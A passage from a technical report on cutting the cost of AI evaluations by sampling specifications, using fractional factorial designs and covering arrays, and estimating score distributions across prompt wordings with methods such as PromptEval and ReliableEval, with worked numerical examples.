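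Sketching was less dependable. In another artificial multiverse, Liu and colleagues made the influential option rare, along with four options that had no effect. Round robin needed 7.7% of the specifications and sketching needed 15.5%, only slightly less than uniform sampling. Leverage depends on how rare an option is, so sketching used draws on the rare options that had no effect.

Neither method beat uniform sampling in the remaining two multiverses. One had eight dimensions with two options each, two of which interacted. The additive model behind sketching has no terms for interactions, and adding all the two-way terms reduced the required sample by only 3%. Round robin includes every option, but not necessarily every pair of options. The invented evaluation has 60 pairs of wording and grader, so a round of 32 draws must miss at least 28 of them.

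In the other multiverse, oversampling did some harm. One influential dimension had a rare option that mattered, while two others had no rare options. In the full results, the dimension with the rare option was less influential than one of those two. Round robin and sketching both drew the rare option more often than its share of the multiverse, which raised nᵢ/N in the Anderson–Darling formula and made the dimension look more influential than it was. This disturbed the ranking even though the influence scores as a whole had a high correlation with the full results. The inverse-probability weights don't solve this, because Liu and colleagues apply them to the mean and not to the influence scores. A team could check for the problem by also comparing the weighted average score under each option, which does not grow just because an option has more draws.

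None of these percentages can serve as a stopping rule. Liu and colleagues knew when to stop because they could compare each sample with the full results. They recorded when a sample met the conditions, but not whether it would still have met them a few draws later. The percentages also depend on the size of the multiverse. In the real multiverse, 9.7% is about 289 specifications, but in the invented evaluation it would be only 116.

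A partial run can be useful even without a precise ranking. Liu and colleagues reran a published analysis of whether female applicants are more likely to get a mortgage, and paused after 46 of its 256 specifications. The two most influential choices were whether to control for race and whether to control for marital status, which matched the original study's finding. The sample also exposed a fault in the multiverse, which used linear models to predict a yes-or-no decision. In a second analysis, 79 of 468 specifications were enough to trace every error and warning to one type of regression. A partial run would likewise help an AI team discover that one of its graders could not parse the answers, because one pass of round-robin sampling would try every grader.

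Luck partly determines how well a sample represents the whole multiverse. *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse?* calls this multiverse sampling uncertainty. It describes 528 ways of processing recordings of brain activity to predict how extraverted people are, and compares samples of 26 chosen by random sampling, stratified sampling and *active learning*, which uses the results so far to choose what to run next. The samples differed in how well they represented the full set, and the one from active learning came closest to the full set's median. This is one multiverse and one outcome, so it's weak evidence that active learning is better in general.

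Other studies have also used adaptive methods. *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses* applies active learning to brain scans, and *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose new runs. Liu and colleagues decided against adapting to the results because they wanted an accurate picture of the whole multiverse. They think adaptive sampling is more useful when a dimension is continuous and the analyst wants to examine a sensitive region closely.

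### From regression results to AI scores

Liu and colleagues did not test how sampling performs when a specification's score changes between runs. The real outcomes in their tests were regression results, and an ordinary regression gives the same answer every time on the same data. Their artificial multiverses included random noise, but each specification had one fixed outcome, and the ranking that the samples had to recover came from those outcomes. An AI specification's score is noisy and can change with the items and from one repeat to the next.

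The noise was also small compared with the effects. In the simplest artificial multiverse, the influential option shifted the outcome by six times the standard deviation of the noise from each dimension, or about 2.7 times that of the total noise from all five dimensions. For a wording that lowered accuracy by 3 points, the same ratio would require the noise in each score to have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly has a standard error of about 6.5 points on 50 questions asked once each. Using the same questions in every specification would cancel some of this error when the team compares wordings, but the rest could still hide a 3-point effect. The team would then need more specifications, or more answers from each, than the percentages in the table suggest.

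Shared questions also affect the confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues use *bootstrapping*, in which they repeatedly resample the specifications already drawn, recalculate the mean or the influence scores each time, and measure how much the results vary. For an AI evaluation, this would show the uncertainty from running only some of the specifications. If the 200 questions were unusually easy, every score would rise, but the interval would be no wider. Short et al. similarly advise against treating specifications as independent samples, because the specifications reuse the same data and many of the same options.

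Liu and colleagues count the share of specifications run, which is a fair measure of cost when each one is a separate script and all take about as long to run. But in the invented evaluation, the graders share outputs. A uniform sample of 120 specifications is 10% of the multiverse, yet it would use about 108 of the 400 combinations of model, wording and scenario variant, so the team would have to generate 27% of the outputs. At the agent price of $1.84 per output, this would cost about $200,000. Running all three graders on those outputs would give the team about 325 specifications instead of 120, and it would pay only for the extra grading.

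## Fractional designs and covering arrays

In random sampling, chance determines which options appear together. If most of the draws with one scenario variant also use the strictest grader, their low scores could come from the variant or the grader. A team can avoid this by choosing combinations that let it separate the effects it cares about. Statisticians call the full grid a *factorial design* and a subset chosen in this way a *fractional factorial design*.

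The same problem can arise in a small prompt experiment. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) describes one on a DeepSeek model that tests two choices about the role a prompt gives the model. Longer prompts and more specific personas can also change the quality and cost of the answers, so the experiment varies length and persona as separate dimensions to distinguish their effects from those of the role.

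### Building a half fraction by hand

Take three dimensions, A, B and C, each of which is either off (−1) or on (+1). The full grid has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. To choose half of them, multiply the three values and keep the combinations whose product is +1. These are the three with a single dimension on and the one with all three on:

| Combination | A | B | C | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
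| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| ABC | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The effect of a dimension is the average score when it is on minus the average score when it is off. For C, this is the average of the last two rows minus the average of the first two.

The last column shows the interaction between A and B, written AB. With all eight combinations, the team would estimate AB by subtracting the average score in the rows marked −1 from the average in those marked +1. But in these four rows, the AB column is identical to the C column, so the estimates of AB and C are the same number, which is the sum of the two effects. This is called *aliasing*. The design also aliases A with BC, and B with AC. More items or repeats would measure each sum more precisely, but would not separate the two effects in it.

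Suppose the score is always 80, except that it falls to 70 when A and B are both on. The four rows then score 80, 80, 80 and 70. The estimated effect of C is 75 − 80 = −5, although C does nothing.

The half the team left out contains the default (everything off), AB, AC and BC. In that half, the AB column is the reverse of the C column, so the estimate for C is its effect minus the AB interaction. Averaging the estimates from both halves cancels the interaction, but that takes all eight runs.

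### A half fraction of real judge scores

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a full grid of this shape. A GPT-4.1 judge compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard, producing a score from 0 to 100, where 50 is a tie. Yorke varied three parts of the judge's instructions:

- **A**: criteria that put accuracy first, instead of the standard ones
- **B**: an answer that gives only the verdict label, without reasoning
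- **C**: a description of the task as coding assistance

The average scores were 53.45 for the default, 52.96 for A, 49.36 for B, 53.87 for C, 49.48 for AB, 53.09 for AC, 49.92 for BC and 49.74 for ABC. The table shows the results each half would have given. It was calculated for this report from these eight averages and does not appear in Yorke's paper.

| Effect on the score | All eight | A, B, C, ABC | Default, AB, AC, BC |
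|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first criteria (A) | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.40 |
| Label only (B) | −3.72 | −3.87 | −3.57 |
| Task description (C) | +0.34 | +0.65 | +0.04 |

From either half alone, the team would have learned that label-only output lowers the score by almost 4 points. But the estimated effect of the task description nearly doubles in the first half and almost disappears in the second.

The eight averages also show where these errors come from. The accuracy-first criteria lower the score by 0.64 points when the judge reasons first and by 0.03 when it gives only a label. Half the difference between these two effects is the AB interaction, +0.30, which is 88% as large as the effect of the description. The first half of the design adds this interaction to the effect of the description (0.34 + 0.30 ≈ 0.65, before rounding), and the second half subtracts it. The label-only effect is also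 aliased with an interaction, AC, but that is only −0.15, or 4% of the effect.

The large effect is still visible in the half design because the interactions here are all small. The design itself does not protect large effects. Some of the +0.30 may also be noise, since rerunning the default setup unchanged moves its score by about a point. The mean is 51.48 in both the first half and the full grid because its only alias, the three-way interaction, is close to zero.

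Another way to use four runs is to test the default and then change one thing at a time. With Yorke's averages, this gives −4.09 for label-only output and +0.42 for the description, so it estimates the large effect worse than the first half does and the small one better. In general, the half fraction's estimates are less noisy because each uses all four scores. Changing one thing at a time uses only two scores per estimate, and shows only how each change affects the default.

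### Resolution

The *resolution* of a design like this is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays the same in every run. In the half fraction above, A × B × C is always +1, so the resolution is three, written III, and the effect of each single dimension is aliased with the interaction of a pair. At resolution V, single-dimension effects are aliased only with interactions among four or more dimensions, and pair interactions only with interactions among three or more.

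Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test five changes to how a small language model is built and trained:

- **G**: a gate on the output of the attention layers
- **M**: a different optimiser, called Muon
- **S**: extra normalisation
- **E**: layers made up of many small "experts", only a few of which are active at a time
- **H**: a different mechanism in place of six of the eight attention layers

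The full grid has 32 combinations. Sengupta ran the 16 in which G × M × S × E × H = +1, each with two random seeds. This design aliases the effect of G with the MSEH interaction, and the GM interaction with the SEH interaction. Interpreting the results as effects of single changes and pairs therefore requires assuming that interactions among three or more changes are negligible. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes this as a common assumption when designers know little in advance.

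The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E lowered it by 0.098 on average, M by 0.051, H by 0.037 and S by 0.019. G, the gate, raised it by 0.002, within the margin of error of 0.004. The largest interaction was 0.012, so the big gains were mostly additive. But when Sengupta added G alone to the plain model, the loss fell by 0.019. Someone who tested each change separately would have kept G, even though it brought almost no benefit on average across the 16 combinations.

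The second seed showed how noisy the runs were, though it could not remove the aliasing. With one seed there are 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate (the mean, five single effects and ten pairs), so no results are left over for measuring noise. Sengupta first estimated the noise with a method that assumes most effects are zero. The repeats showed that this estimate was about six times too high. Under the first estimate only E, M and H stood out, but with the repeats S and several interactions did too. An evaluation team that spends its whole budget on distinct combinations would have the same difficulty estimating noise.

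A fraction can also leave out the combination that matters most to the reader. Sengupta's 16 combinations did not include the plain model or the model with every change except G. An evaluation team should check whether the fraction includes its planned headline specification and add it if not.

### Prompts with a limit on their parts

Some multiverses don't form a full grid. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) studied 15 optional instructions for a maths prompt, such as "Think through this step by step." They allowed exactly three per prompt, because models follow instructions less well when there are many. That gives 455 possible prompts, and no ordinary half fraction fits the rule.

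Xie and colleagues used designs that are *nearly balanced*, in which every instruction appears about equally often and every pair of instructions appears together about equally often. They ran 21 prompts per design on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 200 school maths problems for every prompt. Each prompt has three instructions and therefore three pairs, so a design covers at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The designs can therefore estimate the average effect of each instruction, but not most of the interactions.

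To compare nine designs, Xie and colleagues took the three instructions that ranked best and the three that ranked worst under each design, and tried both sets on new problems. Without added instructions, the model solved about 83% of the problems. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The "best" prompt raised accuracy for only three designs, one of which was a random selection, and the gains of 1.1 to 1.8 points were about the size of their standard errors. As with Yorke's scores, a small design was enough to detect large effects but not small ones.

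### Covering every pair

Sometimes a team only wants to know whether anything breaks. For example, a judge may fail to parse the answers to one wording, or a scenario variant may crash with one model. To find a fault caused by two options together, the team has to run those options together at least once.

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines a *covering array* of strength *t* as a set of runs that includes every combination of options on any *t* dimensions. The four rows of the half fraction above form a covering array of strength 2 because any two of their columns contain all four pairs of values.

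The savings grow quickly with the number of dimensions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten two-option settings, where 12 runs can cover every pair of options from different settings, compared with 1,024 runs for the full grid. Serra and colleagues show an array that needs only 6 runs, but 12 is the fewest that can include every pair equally often, which helps if the team also wants to estimate effects.

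In the invented evaluation, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of wording and scenario variant, and each run can include only one of them. A covering array therefore needs at least 100 runs, and 100 are enough:

1. Number the wordings from 0 to 19 and the scenario variants from 0 to 4.
2. Make one run for each pair of wording and scenario variant, and add their two numbers.
3. Divide the sum by 4 and use the remainder to choose the model.
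4. Divide the same sum by 3 and use the remainder to choose the grader.

Wording 7 with scenario variant 3 gives 10, so that run uses model 2 and grader 1 (counting from 0). The 100 runs include every pair of options from any two dimensions. A random sample of 100 specifications would miss about 35 of the 100 pairs of wording and scenario variant.

Checking for failures also requires far fewer outputs than estimating accuracy. Asking ten items once each per run would take 1,000 outputs. At the agent price of $1.84 per output, that would cost $1,840, compared with $184,000 for asking all 200 items five times each.

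An array of strength 2 can miss faults that occur only when three particular options are combined. The 100 runs test each combination of wording and scenario variant on only one of the four models, so they have a one-in-four chance of catching a fault specific to one model, wording and scenario variant. Covering every set of three options would take at least 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 runs. According to Serra and colleagues, most faults come from interactions among a few components. Their evidence comes from software and other engineered systems, and language models may behave differently.

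Forbidden combinations make the array harder to construct. If the string-matching grader cannot mark two of the wordings, the team cannot simply delete the affected runs, because each is the only run with its pair of wording and scenario variant. In this example, the team can switch those runs to a judge. Serra and colleagues explain that, in general, finding the smallest array goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

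### Why coverage is not enough for an average

A covering array must include each pair of options at least once, but not equally often. An option might appear in many runs because that makes the array shorter, which would distort a plain average. A single low score is also hard to interpret because each run in the invented evaluation contains six pairs of options. The 100-run array cannot detect reversals between models because it never runs two models with the same wording and scenario variant.

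Covering arrays can still give a rough idea of which dimensions matter. She and colleagues simulated how automated systems for lending, opioid risk scoring and policing affect different groups over time. They ranked the influences on fairness using every configuration and then using only a pairwise covering array:

| System | Full grid | Covering array | Agreement between rankings (1 is perfect) |
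|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 33 | 0.78 |
| Opioid risk | 168 | 28 | 0.62 |
| Policing | 105 | 35 | 1.00 |

These were fairly easy tests because, in each system, one dimension accounted for between 69% and 97% of the variation. Agreement was lowest for the opioid array, where everything except the dominant dimension had a very small effect.

*Pimp My LLM* (Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2026) applies pairwise coverage to the settings that control how a language model generates text, such as temperature and the way it stores earlier computations. These settings allow about 9.37 trillion valid configurations. Two algorithms for covering every pair produced samples of 77 and 81 configurations, and a random sampler produced one of 96. Zine and colleagues ran each sampled configuration ten times on 164 programming problems with three models, then trained a statistical model on each sample to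 predict energy use, response time and accuracy.

One pairwise sample predicted energy and response time better than the random sample did, and the other predicted them worse. All three predicted accuracy about equally well. The random sample was slightly larger, so the comparison slightly favors it. Both pairwise samples covered every pair but differed in how well they predicted, so coverage alone did not make a sample good for prediction. Combining all three samples gave the best predictions.

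### Many options and strong interactions

Fractional designs work best when each dimension has two options. A dimension with *k* options has *k* − 1 main effects to estimate, and the number of interaction effects between two dimensions is the product of their main-effect counts. In the invented evaluation, the four dimensions have 3, 19, 4 and 2 main effects. Adding the mean makes 29 quantities, so a design that ignores interactions needs at least 29 specifications. The pairwise interactions add another 197, for a total of 226, of which 190 involve wording.

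When dimensions have unequal numbers of options, a computer can search for a *D-optimal* design, the set of runs that makes the estimates as precise as possible overall. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) did this in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* for systems that look up documents before answering a question. The search chose 242 configurations from the 30,720 that their eight dimensions gave, which they estimated would cost about $600,000 in model fees to run in full.

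They completed only 167 of the planned runs. Twelve timed out, and they dropped 63 others that used a slow technique after a separate test found that it made no measurable difference. The planned design had barely enough runs to estimate the mean, the single effects and all 28 pairwise interactions, which come to 232 quantities, so 167 runs were too few. A team that expects some runs to fail needs spare runs in its design.

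The interactions mattered. Based on their separate gains, the three best techniques for finding the right documents should have improved retrieval by 47% in total, but a system that combined them improved it by only 17%. Levy and colleagues think this is because the techniques partly do the same job. Across 17 combinations, the actual gain fell short of the predicted one by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%. A design that assumes effects add up would have produced the same overestimates.

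In the invented evaluation, the team can avoid this problem by not estimating an effect for each wording. The 20 wordings represent many possible wordings, so the team can draw 5 at random and run each with every combination of model, scenario variant and grader. That takes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations of wording, model and scenario variant. Generating them at full length costs $184,000, the same as the 100-run covering array. No interactions among models, scenario variants and graders would be aliased with one another. The team would learn nothing about failures specific to the other 15 wordings, but it could check for those cheaply with the ten-item version of the array.

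## Estimating scores across many prompts from a few runs

If the team draws 5 of the 20 wordings at random, it learns almost nothing about the other 15. It can instead run all 20 on a few items each and estimate their scores on the rest. This gives an estimate of the *performance distribution*, the spread of one model's scores across wordings. This is worth doing only if wording changes scores meaningfully, and researchers disagree about how much it does.

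### How far wording moves a score

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as punctuation, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of answer options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew 10 formats at random and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When they searched 320 formats, the median gap was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5.

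Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the lower-scoring model would lead by at least 2 points under another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. They had a language model write more than 200 paraphrases per task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested the rest on 100 items each. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, they found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

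Mizrahi and colleagues therefore called for scores based on many prompts, and argued that the right summary score depends on who is using it. A model developer may want the average over paraphrases, because it reflects how robust the model is. The score under the best paraphrase is more useful to someone building a product, who will tune the prompt anyway. The choice of summary can change how models compare. On LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, LLaMA-based models did about as well as T5-based models under their best prompts, but worse on average.

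### Sensitive models or strict graders

Part of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model on which valid answer it gave the highest probability, and otherwise on whether its output began with the expected answer. Mizrahi and colleagues required the output to match the expected answer exactly on the BIG-bench tasks. A model can fail such a check by giving the right answer in an unexpected form, and some prompt wordings make unexpected forms more likely.

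Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation with 7 models, 6 benchmarks and 12 prompt templates (wordings with a gap for the item). They scored the models both with conventional methods and with a judge that compared each written answer with the correct one. The difference between the two was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates, compared with half a point when they used the judge. For the four open models, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge.

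Automatic scoring does not by itself make rankings unstable. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as with the judge (0.96 for both). Wording and grader interact, meaning that the measured effect of wording depends on the grader. A team that varied the wording under one badly designed grader would blame the model for differences that the grader created.

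Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring, but some of their results show that wording still matters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the judge raised the ranking correlation for the same four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. They also had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on only 52% of the questions, and on the other 48%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template. A model's average score can still stay steady across templates if gains on some questions offset losses on others.

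Newer models' scores still vary with prompt wording. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' score ranges across prompts often overlapped so much that someone could pick a prompt to support a preferred ranking.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) covered 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping words for synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. The ranking of models on MMLU hardly changed, because most models lost similar amounts. The ranking was less stable on SQuAD, a reading test, and on AMEGA, a test of whether answers follow clinical guidelines.

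These drops are not directly comparable with the earlier results, because Kostić and colleagues rewrote the test material, such as the questions and answer options, rather than the instructions or formatting around it. In one example, Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knows the theory by its original name could hesitate over the new one, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. None of these studies covers the flagship models of 2026, so a team that uses one of them will have to measure that model's sensitivity.

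### From a sparse table to a distribution

When one model answers each item of the invented evaluation once per wording, with the scenario variant and grader fixed, the results form a table with 20 rows for the wordings and 200 columns for the items. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one, so the average of a row is the model's score with that wording. Filling all 4,000 cells would cost $7,360 at the agent price of $1.84 per output.

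*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which fills a small share of the cells and predicts the rest. It extends the second method in tinyBenchmarks, whose lead author was also Polo. The rows in tinyBenchmarks were different models, while in PromptEval they are different prompt wordings given to one model.

PromptEval chooses the cells by *two-way balanced sampling*:

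1. Find the wordings with the fewest results so far, and pick one of them at random.
2. Among the items not yet run with that wording, find those with the fewest results so far, and pick one at random.
3. Run that item with that wording and record whether the answer is right.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Like round robin, this avoids the gaps that purely random draws leave. It keeps the counts nearly equal for both wordings and items.

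The next step is to fit a simpler form of the tinyBenchmarks formula to the observed cells. Each wording *i* has a single parameter θᵢ in place of a model's set of abilities, and each item *j* has a difficulty βⱼ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If θᵢ equals βⱼ, the probability is 50%. For a wording with θ 1 unit higher, the probability on the same item is 73%. PromptEval uses ordinary logistic regression to find the parameters that make the observed answers most probable, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. It then fills each empty cell with its predicted probability, averages each row, and sorts the averages to read off the quantiles.

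A table with three wordings and four items is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the budget covers 8 of the 12 cells. After six draws, each wording has two results. The seventh draw happens to pick wording A, which still lacks items 3 and 4. Item 3 already has two results and item 4 has one, so A runs item 4. The eighth draw picks wording B and item 2 in the same way, which completes this table:

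| Wording | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| C | – | – | 1 | 0 |

In the best fit, the expected number of right answers in every row and column equals the observed number. Only differences between parameters affect the probabilities, so we can set the average θ of the wordings to 0. The solution is θ = 0.84 for A, −0.84 for B and 0 for C, with difficulties of 0 for items 1 and 2, −0.42 for item 3 and 0.42 for item 4. For example, the three observed cells in row A have fitted probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, which add up to 2, the number of right answers in that row.

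Items 3 and 4 each have one right and one wrong answer, but the model estimates that item 3 is easier because it was run with the two weaker wordings, B and C, while one of item 4's runs used A.

For the missing cell in row A, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−(0.84 + 0.42)) = 0.78. Filling in the other three cells the same way gives the completed table, with predictions in italics:

| Wording | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | PromptEval | Plain average |
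|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | *0.78* | 1 | 69% | 67% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | *0.22* | 31% | 33% |
| C | *0.50* | *0.50* | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The estimated median is 50%, and the scores range from 31% to 69%. Plain averages of the observed cells give almost the same results because two-thirds of the table is full.

The difference grows when there are few results per wording. With 100 wordings and 200 runs, each wording gets two items, so its plain average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If every wording had a 70% chance of answering correctly on every item, about 9 wordings would score 0%, 42 would score 50% and 49 would score 100%. The estimated 5th percentile would be 0% and the 95th would be 100%, although all the wordings are equally good. PromptEval can do better because it uses results from all the wordings to estimate how hard the items are, and results from all the items to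 estimate how good the wordings are.

In the basic version of the model, known as the Rasch model, every wording has its own parameter. Other versions use what the wordings have in common. In these, the parameter depends on features of the text, such as the number of colons or line breaks, or on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the text. With embeddings of 25 numbers, the fit needs about 25 quantities to describe the wordings, even if there are hundreds.

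### How well the estimates matched the full results

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on tables they had already filled, so they knew the true distributions. They made one set themselves by running 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and treated each of its 57 subjects as a separate task. The other two came from the data of Mizrahi and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Templates per task |
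|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 | 100 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 136 to 188 |
| LMentry | 16 | 10 | 226 to 259 |

For every model and task, they revealed 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 cells, with five random draws at each size. Two hundred cells were around 1% of a typical table. They then compared PromptEval's estimates with plain averages of the same cells.

To measure the error, they sorted the true and estimated scores separately, paired them in order, and averaged the gaps between the pairs. If the true scores in the small example were 75%, 50% and 25%, PromptEval's error would be 3.7 points and the plain averages' error would be 5.6. Because this measure sorts both lists, it tests the shape of the distribution, not whether each wording has the right score.

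Every version of PromptEval generally did much better than plain averaging on all three benchmarks. The versions that used features of the text did best overall, although features such as the number of colons worked poorly on LMentry. Ready-made embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model to produce better embeddings sometimes helped a little more, but it took 70 hours of GPU training plus about 350 hours of searching for good settings, and required large amounts of earlier evaluation data.

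The 200 runs were usually enough to estimate the median well, but the 5th and 95th percentiles generally needed more. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 5th percentile as the score a user with no experience of writing prompts might get, and the 95th as the score an expert could get. A safety team is likely to care most about the 5th percentile, which takes more runs to estimate than the median.

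PromptEval's advantage also shrank with only a fifth of the templates, which left 20 for MMLU. With fewer wordings, each one gets more of the budget, so plain averages improve. The invented evaluation has 20 wordings, and 200 runs would give each wording ten items at a cost of $368. PromptEval would probably help there, but less than with 100 wordings. If the team wants only the mean, it can average the 200 answers, because balanced sampling gives every wording equal weight.

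The full MMLU results help explain why studies of prompt sensitivity disagree. For most models, the gap between the best and worst templates within a single subject averaged around 10 points. Across all 57 subjects combined, the gaps were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. A template that helped in one subject often did not help in another, so the effects partly cancelled out.

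Polo and colleagues also varied the instructions to a judge. They wrote 100 prompts for GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers of four models of similar ability to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. The models' own prompts stayed the same. With 1,600 of the 80,500 possible judgements per model, PromptEval again estimated the distribution better than plain averaging. Some judge prompts consistently led to higher scores for all four models, which by itself would not affect their ranking, but the ranking still changed under 36% of the prompts.

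### Where the estimates can mislead

PromptEval's estimates cover only the wordings the team gives it. Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the team must still choose a set of prompts, which is difficult in the same way as choosing one. If all 20 wordings are polite and formal, the 5th percentile doesn't show how the model performs for users who write in fragments. Grading errors also affect the estimates. The BIG-bench Hard answers were scored by exact string matching, so some of the spread that PromptEval recovered there may be the kind that Hua and colleagues attribute to scoring.

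Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of wordings and items grow. The proof assumes that answers follow the formula and that the fitted parameters approach their true values. It gives no margin of error for a 20 by 200 table.

The formula also has no term for interactions between wording and item. Each wording has one parameter, so a wording that helps on one item must help on all of them. But "answer in one word" might help with factual questions and hurt with calculations. The GPQA results suggest that such interactions are common.

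Another problem is that many items may have only one result. An item's best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity if all its answers are right and plus infinity if they are all wrong. A standard remedy is to add a penalty that pulls extreme parameters towards the average. This makes the predictions sensible, but it also affects the spread.

Suppose the true scores of the wordings have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the estimate for each wording has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The estimates will have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the distribution looks much wider than it is. The team can get the most accurate estimate for each wording by shrinking it toward the mean, multiplying its distance from the mean by 3²/5² = 0.36. But the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 points, so the distribution looks too narrow.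 If the scores follow a bell curve, the true 5th percentile is 4.9 points below the mean, but it is 8.2 points below in the raw estimates and 3.0 below in the shrunken ones.

Predictions based on embeddings can hide differences in the same way. Two prompts that differ by a pair of colons probably have very similar embeddings, so PromptEval would predict similar scores for them. In the example from Sclar and colleagues, the real scores were 78 points apart. The few observed results for each prompt would hardly correct this, because with 2 results out of 250 items, predictions make up more than 99% of the prompt's average.

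The team can check for these problems by running a few wordings on every item. These should include some that PromptEval places near the bottom and some that it places in the middle, so the team can see whether the estimated gap between them is real.

### How many wordings are enough

PromptEval uses the whole pool of wordings but fewer items. In ReliableEval, Lior and colleagues instead look for the smallest number of randomly chosen prompts that would represent the pool. They call this a *method of moments* because it describes the distribution of scores by its mean and variance, the first two moments.

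They consider a sample of *n* prompts reliable if, for both moments,

P(|sample value − true value| > ε) < δ

They suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. For the mean, this allows at most a 10% chance of missing the true accuracy by more than one percentage point. The procedure is as follows:

1. Define the changes to the prompt that should preserve its meaning, such as new phrasings, answer formats or example questions.
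2. Run one reference model, preferably a cheap one, on a large number of these prompts. Lior and colleagues used 100, and treat the results as the truth.
3. For each possible *n*, draw many subsets of that size from the 100 and record how far their means and variances are from those of the full set.
4. Take the smallest *n* for which the 95th percentile of these errors is no more than ε.
5. Draw that many prompts at random, run all the models on them, and report the distribution of scores.

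The 95th percentile makes step 4 slightly stricter than the definition, since it allows the error to exceed ε only 5% of the time.

Suppose the reference model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across the 100 prompts. If the errors follow a bell curve, 26 prompts are enough to get within 1 point of the mean of the 100. But the 100 prompts are a sample from a much larger set, and getting within 1 point of that set's mean would take 35. The procedure gives the lower number because it compares each subset with a pool that contains it, so the error is necessarily zero when *n* reaches 100.

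The condition on the variance hardly matters at this setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of 0.0009, so a sample would fail the condition only if its variance were more than ten times too high. The condition on the mean therefore determines *n*, and a team that cares about the spread should set a separate, much smaller ε for the variance.

Lior and colleagues found that the number of prompts required differed between benchmarks, and between models on the same benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a team could use the smaller, cheaper model to find a safe number for the larger one. This is encouraging, but both models come from the same family. Lior and colleagues did not study how the number depends on benchmark size, and made only an initial comparison of different levels of randomness in the outputs.

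ReliableEval works with any kind of score and assumes nothing about how wordings and items combine, while PromptEval in its standard form needs answers scored as right or wrong. But ReliableEval takes many more runs, because it tests every chosen prompt on the full set of items. In the invented evaluation, even 10 wordings on 200 items would take 2,000 runs for each model and scenario variant, ten times the 200 in the PromptEval example. Wording is also only one of several sources of variation, so a team that uses its whole budget on it may neglect a larger one.

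### Finding the best or worst wording

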